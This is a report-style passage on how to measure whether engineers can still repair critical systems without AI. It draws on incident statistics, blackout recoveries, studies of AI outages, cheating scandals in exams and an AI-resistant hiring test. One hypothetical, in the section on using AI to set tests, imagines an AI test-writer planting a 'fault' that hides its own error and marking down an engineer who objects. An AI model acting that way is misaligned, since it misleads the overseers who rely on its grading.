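*Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report by Davidovič, uses simulations to argue that average recovery times are poorly suited to tracking trends. Nash repeated the experiment with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies. The simulation split the incidents in half, shortened every incident in one half and compared the averages. About a third of the time, the average appeared to have gone up. Nash doesn't say in the talk how much shorter the incidents became, and a large reduction would be easier to detect.

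Average incident length can just as easily appear to change when nothing has. Surfing Complexity's blog post *MTTR* (2024) simulated monthly groups of 25 incidents, all drawn from the same distribution. The monthly averages seemed to show a setback in the third month, steady improvement until the eighth and a disaster in the twelfth. The distribution was extreme, with about 62% of incidents lasting one minute and a true average of 15 minutes, so real data may be less misleading.

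A milder example has the same problem. Suppose the invented agency has ten incidents a year, each with a 90% chance of taking one hour to repair and a 10% chance of taking 40 hours. Suppose the team then becomes twice as fast at everything.

| Long repairs that year | Chance | Average before the improvement | Average after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 1.0 hours | 0.5 hours |
| 1 | 39% | 4.9 hours | 2.5 hours |
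| 2 | 19% | 8.8 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 3 or more | 7% | 12.7 hours or more | 6.4 hours or more |

If the year before the improvement had no long repairs and the year after had one, the average would rise from 1 hour to 2.5. Across all the combinations, the agency's average has about a 25% chance of rising even though every kind of repair now takes half as long.

The median, the middle value when the incidents are sorted by length, would show this improvement in almost any year. But it would fall just as much if only the one-hour repairs had become faster. The long repairs are the most likely to need a real diagnosis, and their exact length doesn't affect the median.

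Companies still use the average as a target. On a Google podcast, the engineer Clint Byrum said of the metric that Davidovič had "killed it, and yet the zombie rises again." GitLab's *Incident Metrics* sets a goal of less than 30 minutes to "mitigation", the point at which the harm has stopped. A team can meet that goal by undoing changes it doesn't understand.

The change failure rate has a different weakness. It can fall while the number of failures rises, because AI increases the total number of changes. If the agency used to release 100 changes a year and 10 failed, its rate was 10%. If AI agents now produce 1,000 smaller changes a year and 50 fail, the rate has halved, but engineers have five times as many failures to diagnose and more new code to understand.

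### When the AI makes the repair

Even a perfectly measured recovery time would describe the engineers and their AI together. Suppose that the agency compares 20 incidents from before it adopted AI with 20 similar ones from last year:

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to recovery | 4 hours | 1.5 hours |
| An engineer stated the correct cause before any AI did | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

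The households are better off because their payments arrive sooner. The average would have hidden the warning in the second row. That row doesn't prove that the engineers can no longer diagnose the other 15 faults, because the AI may have answered before they had time to look.

The agency should record one of three results for each incident: an engineer stated the correct cause before seeing an AI diagnosis, an engineer tried and failed, or nobody tried. The engineer on call would write down the suspected cause and the evidence for it before opening the AI's answer. Asking for evidence makes a lucky guess less likely to count. The habit may also be useful in itself, since one source in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues lists pasting error messages into an AI chat without first forming a hypothesis as a sign of cognitive debt.

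With 400,000 households waiting for money, nobody should withhold a useful diagnosis just to measure what people understand. A second engineer could work from the same logs without AI while the first uses every tool available. If no second engineer is free, someone who missed the incident could try to diagnose it from the saved logs the next day.

If an AI agent starts fixing routine faults before anyone gets a call, the engineers will see only the difficult ones, and their success rate will fall even if they know as much as ever. The reviewer should therefore compare similar faults over time, and record when the AI was wrong and whether anyone noticed. The VOID (2024) announced a report on software incidents that found automation could make problems worse.

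### Restarting the grid in Spain, Portugal and Ukraine

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025 shows that operators can restore a service well before anyone explains why it failed. Power failed shortly after 12:30 p.m. Operators restored it with help from hydroelectric plants and links with France and Morocco, according to ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025), a notice from the EU agency for energy regulators.

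Some early attempts at a black start failed and lines repeatedly disconnected, according to Power Peak Digest, a trade publication that summarized the official factual report. By 3:30 p.m., eight separately restarted areas were running in Spain. Portugal's transmission system was fully restored at 12:22 a.m. and Spain's at 4 a.m., roughly 12 and 15.5 hours after the blackout.

Finding the cause of the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 took almost 11 months. A panel of 45 experts set out the sequence of events in October 2025, according to *28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025), an announcement from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators. The root-cause analysis followed in the final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) attributes the failure to a combination of factors, including oscillations and gaps in voltage control,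 which led to rapid voltage increases and a cascade of generators disconnecting.

The operators restored power long before anyone could fully explain why it had failed. They evidently knew how to rebuild a grid and how to carry on when the first attempts didn't work, but that is different from knowing why the grid collapsed.

A black start can fail because of a faulty generator, a wrong setting or a mistake by staff, so the number of failed attempts is weak evidence of what anyone knew. To judge that, a reviewer would need to know who worked out why each attempt failed, and how. It's also unclear how long the restart would have taken without help from France and Morocco.

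Even experts can't diagnose a fault without enough data. Digital Substation, another trade publication, reports that the grid had too few high-speed measuring devices for investigators to fully reconstruct the oscillations before the blackout. Its summary of the final report also recommends mandatory black-start tests every three years, as in North America, or after significant changes to voltage-control or protection equipment.

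Ukraine's blackout of December 23, 2015 was a more direct test of working without automation. Attackers took remote control of computers at three regional electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. Crews went to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. Two months later, a US government team that investigated the attack reported that the distributors were still operating under constraints.

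The crews could clearly run the network without the control system. But closing a breaker doesn't require knowing how the attackers got in, and repairing the computers was a separate, slower job. The recovery also depended on equipment that people could operate by hand and enough crews to reach it. A distributor with skilled engineers but few field staff might have done worse.

### AI outages as natural experiments

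When an AI service fails, thousands of people lose access at once without choosing to. Researchers can compare these people's work before, during and after the outage, which avoids the difficulty of recruiting volunteers to work without AI.

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, studied people who write automated trading programs for the Ethereum and Base blockchains, where anyone can see when an account releases a new program and what it trades. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of Ethereum accounts releasing a new program fell to 67% of its usual level (95% interval 49% to 92%), and two days later it was at 66%. Over four days, releases were about 15% lower, though the interval runs from almost no change to a 31% drop.

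The programs that were already running kept trading at their normal rate. The same people released other kinds of programs about as often as usual, which makes a general slowdown a less likely explanation. Similarly, an organization that depends on AI to change its software but not to run it might not notice an outage unless it needed a repair that day.

However, traders can wait for the AI to return, so fewer releases don't show that they couldn't work without it. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked ten heavy users to give up AI for four working days and keep a diary. Some put tasks off until the study was over. One student said they wouldn't have taken part if they'd had a coding assignment that week. A junior developer described themself as someone "who can't even catch a bug", and blamed a habit of copying code back and forth without understanding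 its context. The study chose people for their dependence on AI and didn't test their work, so it helps explain why output falls in an outage but can't show how much ability anyone has lost.

A ban in Italy caused a longer interruption in 2023, when Italians lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared programmers there with programmers in France and Portugal, using 88,022 GitHub accounts in all. Losing ChatGPT reduced output by 6.4%, as measured by new projects, commits and proposed changes.

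*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared only the four days before the ban with the four days after. It found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of work, and less experienced users did more and better work without ChatGPT. But Bonabi and colleagues point out that it also found that programmers closed fewer issues. This is the result closest to repair because issues include bug reports, though they also include feature requests. Both studies describe the tools of 2023, when programmers had handed over far less of their work to AI.

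People who have learned from an AI tool may barely need it during an outage. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support agents who had used an assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down, though their work was probably more repetitive than diagnosing a new fault. By contrast, NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"* reports one startup founder's estimate of the damage from a single outage, which is far larger than any of the measured effects.

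Wu's registry also helps estimate how often AI will be unavailable when an agency needs it. From January 2025 to late October 2026, it lists 838 hours of disruptions for Anthropic's developer services and 887 for OpenAI's, counting only disruptions that lasted between 1 and 24 hours. That is between 5% and 6% of the period for each company, well below the 12.5% limit for the invented agency. Many of the disruptions were presumably partial, so these figures probably overstate how often AI was unavailable, but they also leave out shorter outages and all the times when a working AI gave bad advice.

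Among the disruptions with a stated cause, 27% began with a cloud provider. An agency that rents its computers from the same provider could lose its AI and its payment system at once. The true share is uncertain because 95% of the AI companies' status reports gave no cause.

### When AI-written code causes the incident

Some evidence suggests that live systems now break more often after changes. Wheeler cites industry data from thousands of developers in which incidents per pull request (a proposed change to the code) tripled. The share of pull requests that teams merged without any review also rose sharply. Wheeler also cites a study of hundreds of thousands of AI-written commits. The AI tools removed more superficial flaws than they added, but added more bugs that appear only when the program runs, which people on call have to diagnose.

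These figures don't show that people struggled with the diagnosis. A team might cause three times as many incidents and fix each one within minutes. Tavantzis and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI-written code takes more mental effort to troubleshoot, and some practitioners report the same, but organizations would need better incident records to show how often this extra effort delays a repair. The details Nash lists for the VOID include an incident's date, duration and severity, but not who found the cause or whether AI wrote the faulty change.

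### Testing Wheeler's prediction

Such records could settle a disagreement about the bus factor. Wheeler argues that authorship no longer shows who understands AI-written code. On systems with a lot of such code, Wheeler expects measures of understanding to predict how well teams resolve incidents, and expects the bus factor not to. Teams with a healthy bus factor but poor understanding should take longer to recover from unfamiliar faults, pass them on more often and need more attempts to fix them. Wheeler accepts that the argument is wrong if the bus factor goes on predicting these outcomes as well as it did before AI.

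A full test has to wait for a way to measure a whole team's understanding, but a rough version could start sooner with planted faults. Researchers would recruit many organizations, calculate each system's bus factor, test its engineers without AI and then follow its incidents for a year or more. In simplified form, they would estimate:

repair outcome = a + b × bus factor + c × test score + controls

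The outcome could be whether the team restored correct service within its deadline. The controls would include the size of the system, the number of staff and the difficulty of each fault. On AI-heavy systems, Wheeler expects b to be close to zero and c to be clearly positive.

The study would also need systems that people wrote themselves, for comparison. Wheeler's condition assumes that the bus factor once predicted how incidents went, but the older studies mostly checked it against developers' opinions and the survival of projects. If it never predicted repair, finding b close to zero on AI-heavy systems would not show that AI had changed anything.

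A third possibility is that neither measure predicts much because the AI makes most of the repairs. To distinguish this from a failure of the test, researchers would need to know who diagnosed each fault and separately examine incidents where the AI was unavailable or wrong. Such incidents are rare. If a system has 20 unfamiliar incidents a year and its AI is unavailable 5% of the time, about one incident a year would happen without the AI.

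A study would need about 85 systems to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.3 between test scores and repair outcomes. Showing that one measure predicts better than the other would usually require more. No agency could do this alone, but an industry regulator could if it required operators of critical systems to record their incidents in the same way and to test their engineers before the incidents happened.

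## Which measures can still be trusted when everyone has AI help

Until someone runs such a study, an assessor has to choose measures without knowing how well any of them predicts repairs. The assessor can still rule out many of them by asking whether a team that doesn't understand the system could pass with a good AI model and a month's notice.

A pass is informative only if teams that don't understand their system rarely get one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, makes this exact:

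odds of understanding after a pass = odds before × (chance of passing with understanding ÷ chance of passing without it)

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that the engineers at the invented benefits agency understand their payment system. The engineers pass a quiz at their desks, which 95% of teams that understand their system would pass, but so would 90% of teams that don't understand theirs but have AI. The assessor's estimate rises to only 51%. If the engineers instead pass a supervised test, which 80% of teams that understand their system would pass but only 10% of other teams would, the estimate rises to 89%. The supervised test is more useful, even though more teams that understand their system fail it.

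The costs in the table are rough estimates for the invented agency.

| Measure | Could the team pass without understanding? | Cost | Easiest way to game it | What would expose the gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus factor | Yes | A few hours for a script | Share out the merging of AI-written changes | Approvals within minutes and without comments |
| Workforce survey | Yes | An hour per manager | Answer for the team and its AI together | Managers can't name anyone who could repair a given module |
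| Knowledge audit | Yes | A week or two of managers' time | Have AI write the missing documents, then rate the knowledge as documented | A successor gets stuck when using the documents on a realistic task |
| Written test | Yes at a desk, less easily in a supervised room | A week to write, two hours per engineer | Paste the questions into an AI model, or memorize its answers to likely questions | Scores drop on new questions under supervision |
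| Spoken explanation | Sometimes | 20 half-hour interviews | Rehearse an explanation that AI wrote | A fluent account followed by wrong predictions |
| Seeded fault | Yes with AI or a leaked fault, otherwise rarely | A day or two to prepare each fault, plus the engineers' time | Compare the copy with the live software | An engineer goes straight to the faulty line without opening a log |
| Unassisted drill | Rarely, if the fault is new and nobody leaks it | Up to 16 engineer-hours per drill, plus preparation | Learn the scenario beforehand | The pair never consider a wrong cause |
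| Incident record | Yes, if it contains only recovery times | An hour or two per incident | Let AI make the repair and credit an engineer | The AI's diagnosis has an earlier time stamp than the engineer's |

A team that uses a month's notice to learn how the modules work deserves to pass, though it may have forgotten much of this a year later. A poor result on an easily gamed measure is usually credible unless the team wanted one, because a team that can't pass even with AI and a month's notice probably has a real problem.

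### Why measures fail under pressure

In its popular form, Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. People under pressure look for the easiest way to raise a score. When engineers had to study a module before they could explain it, the easiest way to pass an explanation check also produced understanding. With AI, they can pass more easily without studying the module.

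A proxy can also stop reflecting people's understanding without any pressure or cheating. The invented agency's bus factor rose when engineers merged the modules that an AI agent had rewritten, although nobody was trying to raise it. Rules against cheating wouldn't have helped, so the only remedy is a different measure.

Staff or managers may inflate a score on purpose. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites research in which people who knew their work left a data trail, and cared how the data represented them, changed how they worked to shape the data. If the agency starts reading review comments for signs of understanding, its engineers may start posting long AI-written comments. Better supervision helps, and so does attaching fewer consequences to the score.

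Other people benefit from a low score. An engineer who wants to be indispensable may say that no colleague could repair the eligibility rules, and a manager who wants two more staff may report that nobody understands the ledger. We don't know how often this happens. Passing a supervised drill is hard to fake, but the drill offers little protection against deliberate failure, because a pair who know the answer can sit for eight hours without giving it. An assessor can at least test the colleagues instead of asking about them, and compare the results with real incidents. If an engineer fails every ledger test but repairs the ledger in a real incident, they know more than the tests suggest.

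### Cheating with and without AI

In January 2014, the US Air Force discovered that nuclear missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been cheating on their proficiency tests. *Air Force, Global Strike Command taking aggressive action* (Raatz, 2014) reports that the tests were monthly and had a pass mark of 90%. Four officers, whom investigators nicknamed "the librarians", passed answers to others, partly by text message. *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring* (Burns, 2014) reports that the Air Force identified 100 crew members as potentially involved and cleared nine of them. At least 82 faced discipline for cheating or for knowing about it and saying nothing, and the Air Force fired nine commanders.

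Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014) reports that the base had roughly 190 launch officers, so nearly half may have been involved. The cheating began as early as November 2011 and lasted two years. The Air Force did not detect it from the monthly scores and found out only through an unrelated drug investigation.

Many of the officers may have known the material. WRVO (2014), a public radio station, reports that they believed they needed perfect scores to be promoted. The Christian Science Monitor's *Air Force scandal* reports that the general in charge of the nuclear force blamed commanders' focus on perfection and their "unrelenting testing and inspections". After the discovery, nearly the whole missile force had to retake the exam. Of the 472 officers who retook it, 95.6% passed, in line with earlier averages, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force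 Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam*. That figure covers all three missile bases, so it could hide a lower pass rate at Malmstrom. But it suggests that many officers cheated to turn a pass into a perfect score, and that a pass rate is a poor indicator of cheating.

Losing confidence in a test can leave an organization short of staff. Raatz reports that the Air Force temporarily decertified 92 crew members, and that the others went from eight alert shifts a month to ten. The invented agency has only six on-call engineers and could hardly suspend three of them.

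Accountants also shared test answers long before they had chatbots, including on some tests meant to develop their integrity. In 2024, the US audit regulator fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million for answer sharing and for misleading investigators (PCAOB, 2024). CFO Dive reports that hundreds of professionals took part between 2017 and 2022 and that the regulator had sanctioned nine firms for exam cheating since 2021. In 2025, the Dutch affiliates of Deloitte, EY and PwC paid fines totaling another $8.5 million (Ho, 2025).

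These accountants needed a colleague who had the answers. Someone with an AI model doesn't, so there are also fewer messages for an investigator to find. The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026) describes a partner who uploaded training material to an AI tool to answer questions in a course about using AI. The firm fined the partner A$10,000. International Accounting Bulletin's *KPMG Australia penalises partner* reports that, after introducing stronger monitoring, the firm had found 28 cases of staff using AI in internal exams since July 2025. HRD's *KPMG partner fined over AI exam breach* puts the firm's staff at about 10,000, so the cases amount to less than 0.3% of them. The true share could be far higher, since monitoring an employer's computers won't catch someone who photographs the screen with a personal phone.

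Since March 2026, the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) has required students to take their exams at an exam center unless their country has none, according to its *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams*. The FAQs attribute the change to evolving technology without mentioning AI, but Scottish Financial News' *ACCA abandons remote exams as AI cheating outpaces safeguards* reports that ACCA's chief executive linked it to AI.

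Pass rates barely changed when remote students had to start coming in for exams, although they might have dropped if many of those students had been cheating. PQ Magazine's *Your ACCA December 2025 pass rates* and OpenTuition's *ACCA pass rates March 2026 exams* (2026) cover the last session before the change and the first one after it. The pass rate for the advanced audit paper rose from 38% to 42%, and the rates for the other three optional papers changed by at most one percentage point. But the vast majority of students had already been using exam centers. If 5% sat remotely and cheating raised their pass rate by 30 percentage points, ending it would lower the overall rate by only 1.5 points. An average can hide cheating by a small group, as the missile crews' pass rate did.

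### A hiring test that AI could pass

A tester can allow AI instead of banning it, and set tasks that AI can't do alone. Anthropic tried this with the take-home test it uses to hire engineers who make code run faster. In January 2026, Hume explained in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* that Anthropic had to keep redesigning the test because of new versions of Claude, its own AI model. More than 1,000 candidates had taken the test since early 2024.

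| Version of the test | What Claude did |
|---|---|
| Speed up a program for a simulated chip in four hours | Opus 4 beat almost all human applicants |
| Start from where Opus 4 had struggled; two hours | Opus 4.5 passed in under an hour and matched the best human result within two |
| A harder problem taken from Hume's own work | Opus 4.5 solved it when it had longer to think |
| Puzzles with a tiny and very unusual set of instructions | Opus 4.5 failed |

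Some colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume didn't want to, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because the engineers use AI at work. Others suggested requiring candidates to do substantially better than Claude alone. But people typically spend half of the two hours understanding the problem, and Hume worried that they would constantly be behind, working out what Claude had done after the fact, in which case their best strategy might have been to sit back and watch it work.

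The puzzles solved this, but they no longer resembled the job. Hume wrote that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have". The invented agency needs a realistic test, because a strange puzzle would measure ingenuity rather than knowledge of the payment system. The puzzles may also stop working, since the second version worked for only several months before the next model beat it.

An unaided test doesn't have to be too hard for AI if the assessor can keep AI out of the room. Hume's approach is more useful for drills in which people work with AI. If the model can repair a fault alone, the pair's success doesn't show what the person contributed. The agency should first run the model alone on each fault and include some faults in the drill that it fails to repair.

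### Work records compared with AI-free tests

AI help can improve people's results in practice while lowering their performance without it. Yao cites an experiment in high school mathematics in which access to a standard version of ChatGPT raised grades on practice problems by 48% but lowered grades on an exam without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints also raised practice grades, without the loss on the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have thought both versions helped.

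Yao looked for a similar pattern among competitive programmers, following 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025 on Codeforces, a website where anyone can practice and compete. Some of them were also on the rosters of two international contests that hold supervised finals without AI. Nobody recorded who had used AI on the website, so Yao inferred it when users' practice submissions showed them solving more problems on the first attempt, making fewer attempts per problem and retrying less often soon after a failure.

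Among users who weren't on a contest roster, a pattern stronger by one standard deviation was associated with gaining about 18 fewer rating points, or 6% of the average gain after ChatGPT's release. Among users on the rosters, the pattern had no clear relationship with improvement. At the university contest, competitors who had started after AI coding tools arrived did slightly better if they had shifted further toward the pattern. Their teams solved an estimated 0.16 more problems, out of an average of 4.8, measured against the trend among competitors who started before the tools arrived.

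Yao's explanation is that some people let AI do their practice for them while others use it to practice more effectively, and the two groups' records look alike. The contests' qualifying rounds remove the people who can't perform without AI. If this is right, the invented agency's records of merged changes could help assess engineers who have passed a test without AI, but couldn't replace that test.

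The evidence for this explanation is fairly weak. The timing of the shift in practice did not closely match the release of AI tools, and contest coaching could explain part of the difference between the groups. More of the roster users had also become inactive and dropped out of the comparison, so Yao calls it only suggestive. The contest result for newer competitors is based on 67 people. The experiment with mathematics students is better evidence that practice records can mislead, because the researchers controlled which tool each student had.

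An AI-free test also doesn't teach the skill it measures. A contest can turn away everyone who fails, but the agency has only six engineers, so it needs to train any who fail.

### Making a test hard to game

Supervision is the most important defense, because most of the others are useless if an engineer can consult AI during the test. Supervision is becoming harder even in exam halls. In November 2026, Ofqual, England's exams regulator, warned exam boards about AI-enabled wearable devices and told them to train staff by summer 2027 to spot misuse. Its *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026) adds that "we cannot rely on invigilators alone". The invented agency has an easier job than a school with hundreds of students. It can provide the computers, cut off the room's internet, collect phones, watches and smart glasses, and seat an observer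 next to the pair.

Some educators object to testing people unaided. *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports a provost's view that going back to in-person exams would test students' skills poorly. This is a good objection to using an unaided test to predict how well people work with AI, but it doesn't apply when an agency wants to know what would happen during an AI outage.

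Surprise drills are hard to keep secret. Somebody has to prepare the copy of the system and arrange cover, and in a team of six, colleagues will notice. If two pairs get the same fault on different days, the first pair can also tell the second the answer, as the missile officers did by text message. The agency should test both pairs at the same time or give them different faults.

Using each fault only once makes leaked answers useless, but it also makes results harder to compare from year to year. If the agency's pairs repair 11 of 20 faults this year and 15 of 20 next year, the second set may simply have been easier. To check, engineers from another agency could try a few faults from each set.

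Random selection of staff fails if the people selected can excuse themselves. The agency should decide in advance which absences it accepts and draw a new date for anyone who misses a drill, rather than quietly replacing them.

Follow-up questions in person can reveal a memorized answer. Times Higher Education's *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (2026) attributes the revival to deans' fear of "cognitive surrender", a term that researchers cited by Yao use for adopting AI's suggestions with little scrutiny. But Wheeler warns that people can appear to understand something when they don't, as students do when they pass an exam on material they haven't grasped, and advises treating any score for comprehension as an estimate that somebody may have gamed. An examiner can make it harder to appear to understand by changing the question on the spot. After an engineer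 explains why the scheduler waits for the bank's acknowledgment, the examiner might ask what would happen if the acknowledgment listed only half the households, then run the copy to check the answer.

Outside examiners have less reason to want a good score. At Malmstrom, the unit that ran the monthly tests belonged to the same group as the crews it tested. The Air Force also had outside inspections, which its secretary cited as a reason for confidence, but they had not uncovered the cheating. Examiners also aren't independent in practice if they rely on what an organization tells them, as the Dutch KPMG case shows, so they need to watch the drills themselves. Outsiders who don't know the system will need an insider's help to prepare realistic faults, and that insider could leak them. Preparing three times as many faults as needed and letting the examiner draw from them on the day would make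 a leak less useful.

### Using AI to set the test

With AI, several of these defenses could take much less work. Hume had Claude build a new version of the hiring test in under a day. A model could write dozens of faults for the agency's payment system, so that nobody had to reuse one. A person could then check that each fault causes wrong payments and that the engineers could reasonably trace it.

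The main risk is that the model doesn't understand the system either. If the model that wrote the eligibility module got the law wrong, it might plant a "fault" that corrects its own mistake, then mark down an engineer who objects. The agency should use a different model and check the expected payments against the law. It should also keep the conversation out of any account the engineers can open.

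AI is also good at finding weaknesses in a test. On one version of the hiring test, Claude found an approach that Hume hadn't thought of and that wouldn't have worked in the real case, so Hume changed the problem to rule it out. The agency could have a model attempt every question and fault before people do. To answer this section's opening question, the agency could also give two programmers who have never seen the system an AI model and a month to prepare, then test them under the same conditions as the staff. If they pass without having learned how the system works, the test needs changing.

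An AI examiner could question all six engineers about all ten modules every month, which no human examiner would have time for. It could vary its questions, follow up on vague answers and keep a full record. It is unclear whether it could tell a rehearsed explanation from understanding. Someone would still have to supervise, because an engineer taking the exam alone could get answers from a second AI model. The examiner might also accept a wrong answer that matches its own misunderstanding. Until someone tests AI-run oral exams, they are better for practice and for finding modules that need attention than for deciding whether a team passes.

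### Combining conflicting results

Suppose the invented agency's director learns that the bus factor has risen from 2 to 3, that the team found 8 of 10 planted faults in a test announced in advance, and that randomly chosen pairs repaired 11 of 20 faults in drills without AI.

The three measures have no common scale, so their average depends on how the director converts the bus factor to a percentage. Counting the higher bus factor as full marks gives an average of 78% (from 100, 80 and 55), while counting it as three engineers out of six gives 62%. Neither figure is a probability. An average would also let the agency offset failed repairs by spreading AI-written changes among more engineers.

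It makes more sense to start with the drill result, which is the closest to the agency's claim and the hardest to game. It already shows that the agency is missing its target of nine in ten.

The planted-fault test helps explain why. Its 80% result was for all six engineers together. For a random pair, the test implied 54%, close to the 55% in the drills. The two results therefore don't conflict, although the match may be partly luck, because both samples were small and the drills also required a working fix.

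The bus factor adds no information here because an AI agent wrote all ten modules. The director should conclude that the agency can't yet rely on its engineers to repair the system without AI, and that most pairs of engineers don't know enough between them to cover every module. Training should begin with the two modules where nobody found the planted fault.

If instead the pairs had repaired 19 of 20 faults without AI but the whole team had found only 3 of 10 planted faults, the director should find out whether the drill faults had leaked or the planted ones were unusually hard. A less trustworthy measure can justify a closer look at a better one, but shouldn't override it. Liu, who developed the stress test with bad AI advice, similarly advises against combining the test's two forms into one number.

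### What a small team should use

A team of six can manage with three measures:

- **A list of names.** For each module, the team writes down who could find a new fault in it without AI. This takes about an hour every few months. It is easy to game, so the team should use it only to plan training and choose what to test.
- **Four surprise drills a year without AI.** Each uses two engineers drawn by lot and a fault from outside the team. A neighboring organization could supply the faults in exchange for the same service. Drills of up to eight hours would take at most 64 engineer-hours a year, or about 11 hours per person.
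- **A short record of each incident.** The most important entry is whether an engineer found the cause before seeing an AI diagnosis.

Four drills a year can expose a large gap between a team's repair rate and a target of nine in ten. If the agency's pairs repair 55% of faults, they have only a 9% chance of passing all four drills (0.55⁴), so the agency would probably see at least one failure within a year. A single failure isn't proof of a problem, because a pair that meets the target exactly would still fail at least one of four drills about a third of the time. Proving that a team meets the target would take 29 successes in a row, or more than seven years at this rate.

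The team doesn't need to calculate its bus factor regularly, since six people can see who works on what. It can also skip written quizzes except as practice. The results should lead to training and have no effect on pay or promotion. Otherwise the engineers would have the same reason to cheat as the missile officers.

### What a national operator should use

A national operator, such as one that runs payment systems or power grids at many sites, can afford more and needs stronger evidence. Outside examiners should run its unaided drills and choose the sites, dates, staff and faults at random. Two other groups of staff should attempt to repair some of the same faults, one with their usual AI tools and the other with AI that gives bad advice. The operator also needs incident records in the same format at every site and a single knowledge audit that names people across all sites, so that managers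 can see when several sites depend on the same expert.

Suppose an operator has ten sites and runs six unaided drills a year at each. The 60 drills would take up to 960 engineer-hours and give a reasonable national estimate. But if nine sites can repair 95% of faults and the tenth only 30%, the national rate is 88.5%, which makes a serious shortfall at one site look like a small one at every site.

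The operator should therefore report each site's results separately. It could send the examiners back to any site that fails two or more of its six drills.

| Share of faults a site can repair | Chance that it fails two or more of six drills |
|---|---|
| 95% | 3% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 30% | 99% |

This rule would almost always flag the worst site and rarely flag a good one. It would miss a mediocre site about four times in ten, so the operator should also add up each site's results over several years, as long as its staff and software haven't changed too much. Even a site that passes all six drills could plausibly have a failure rate as high as 39%, so one perfect year doesn't justify ending its drills.
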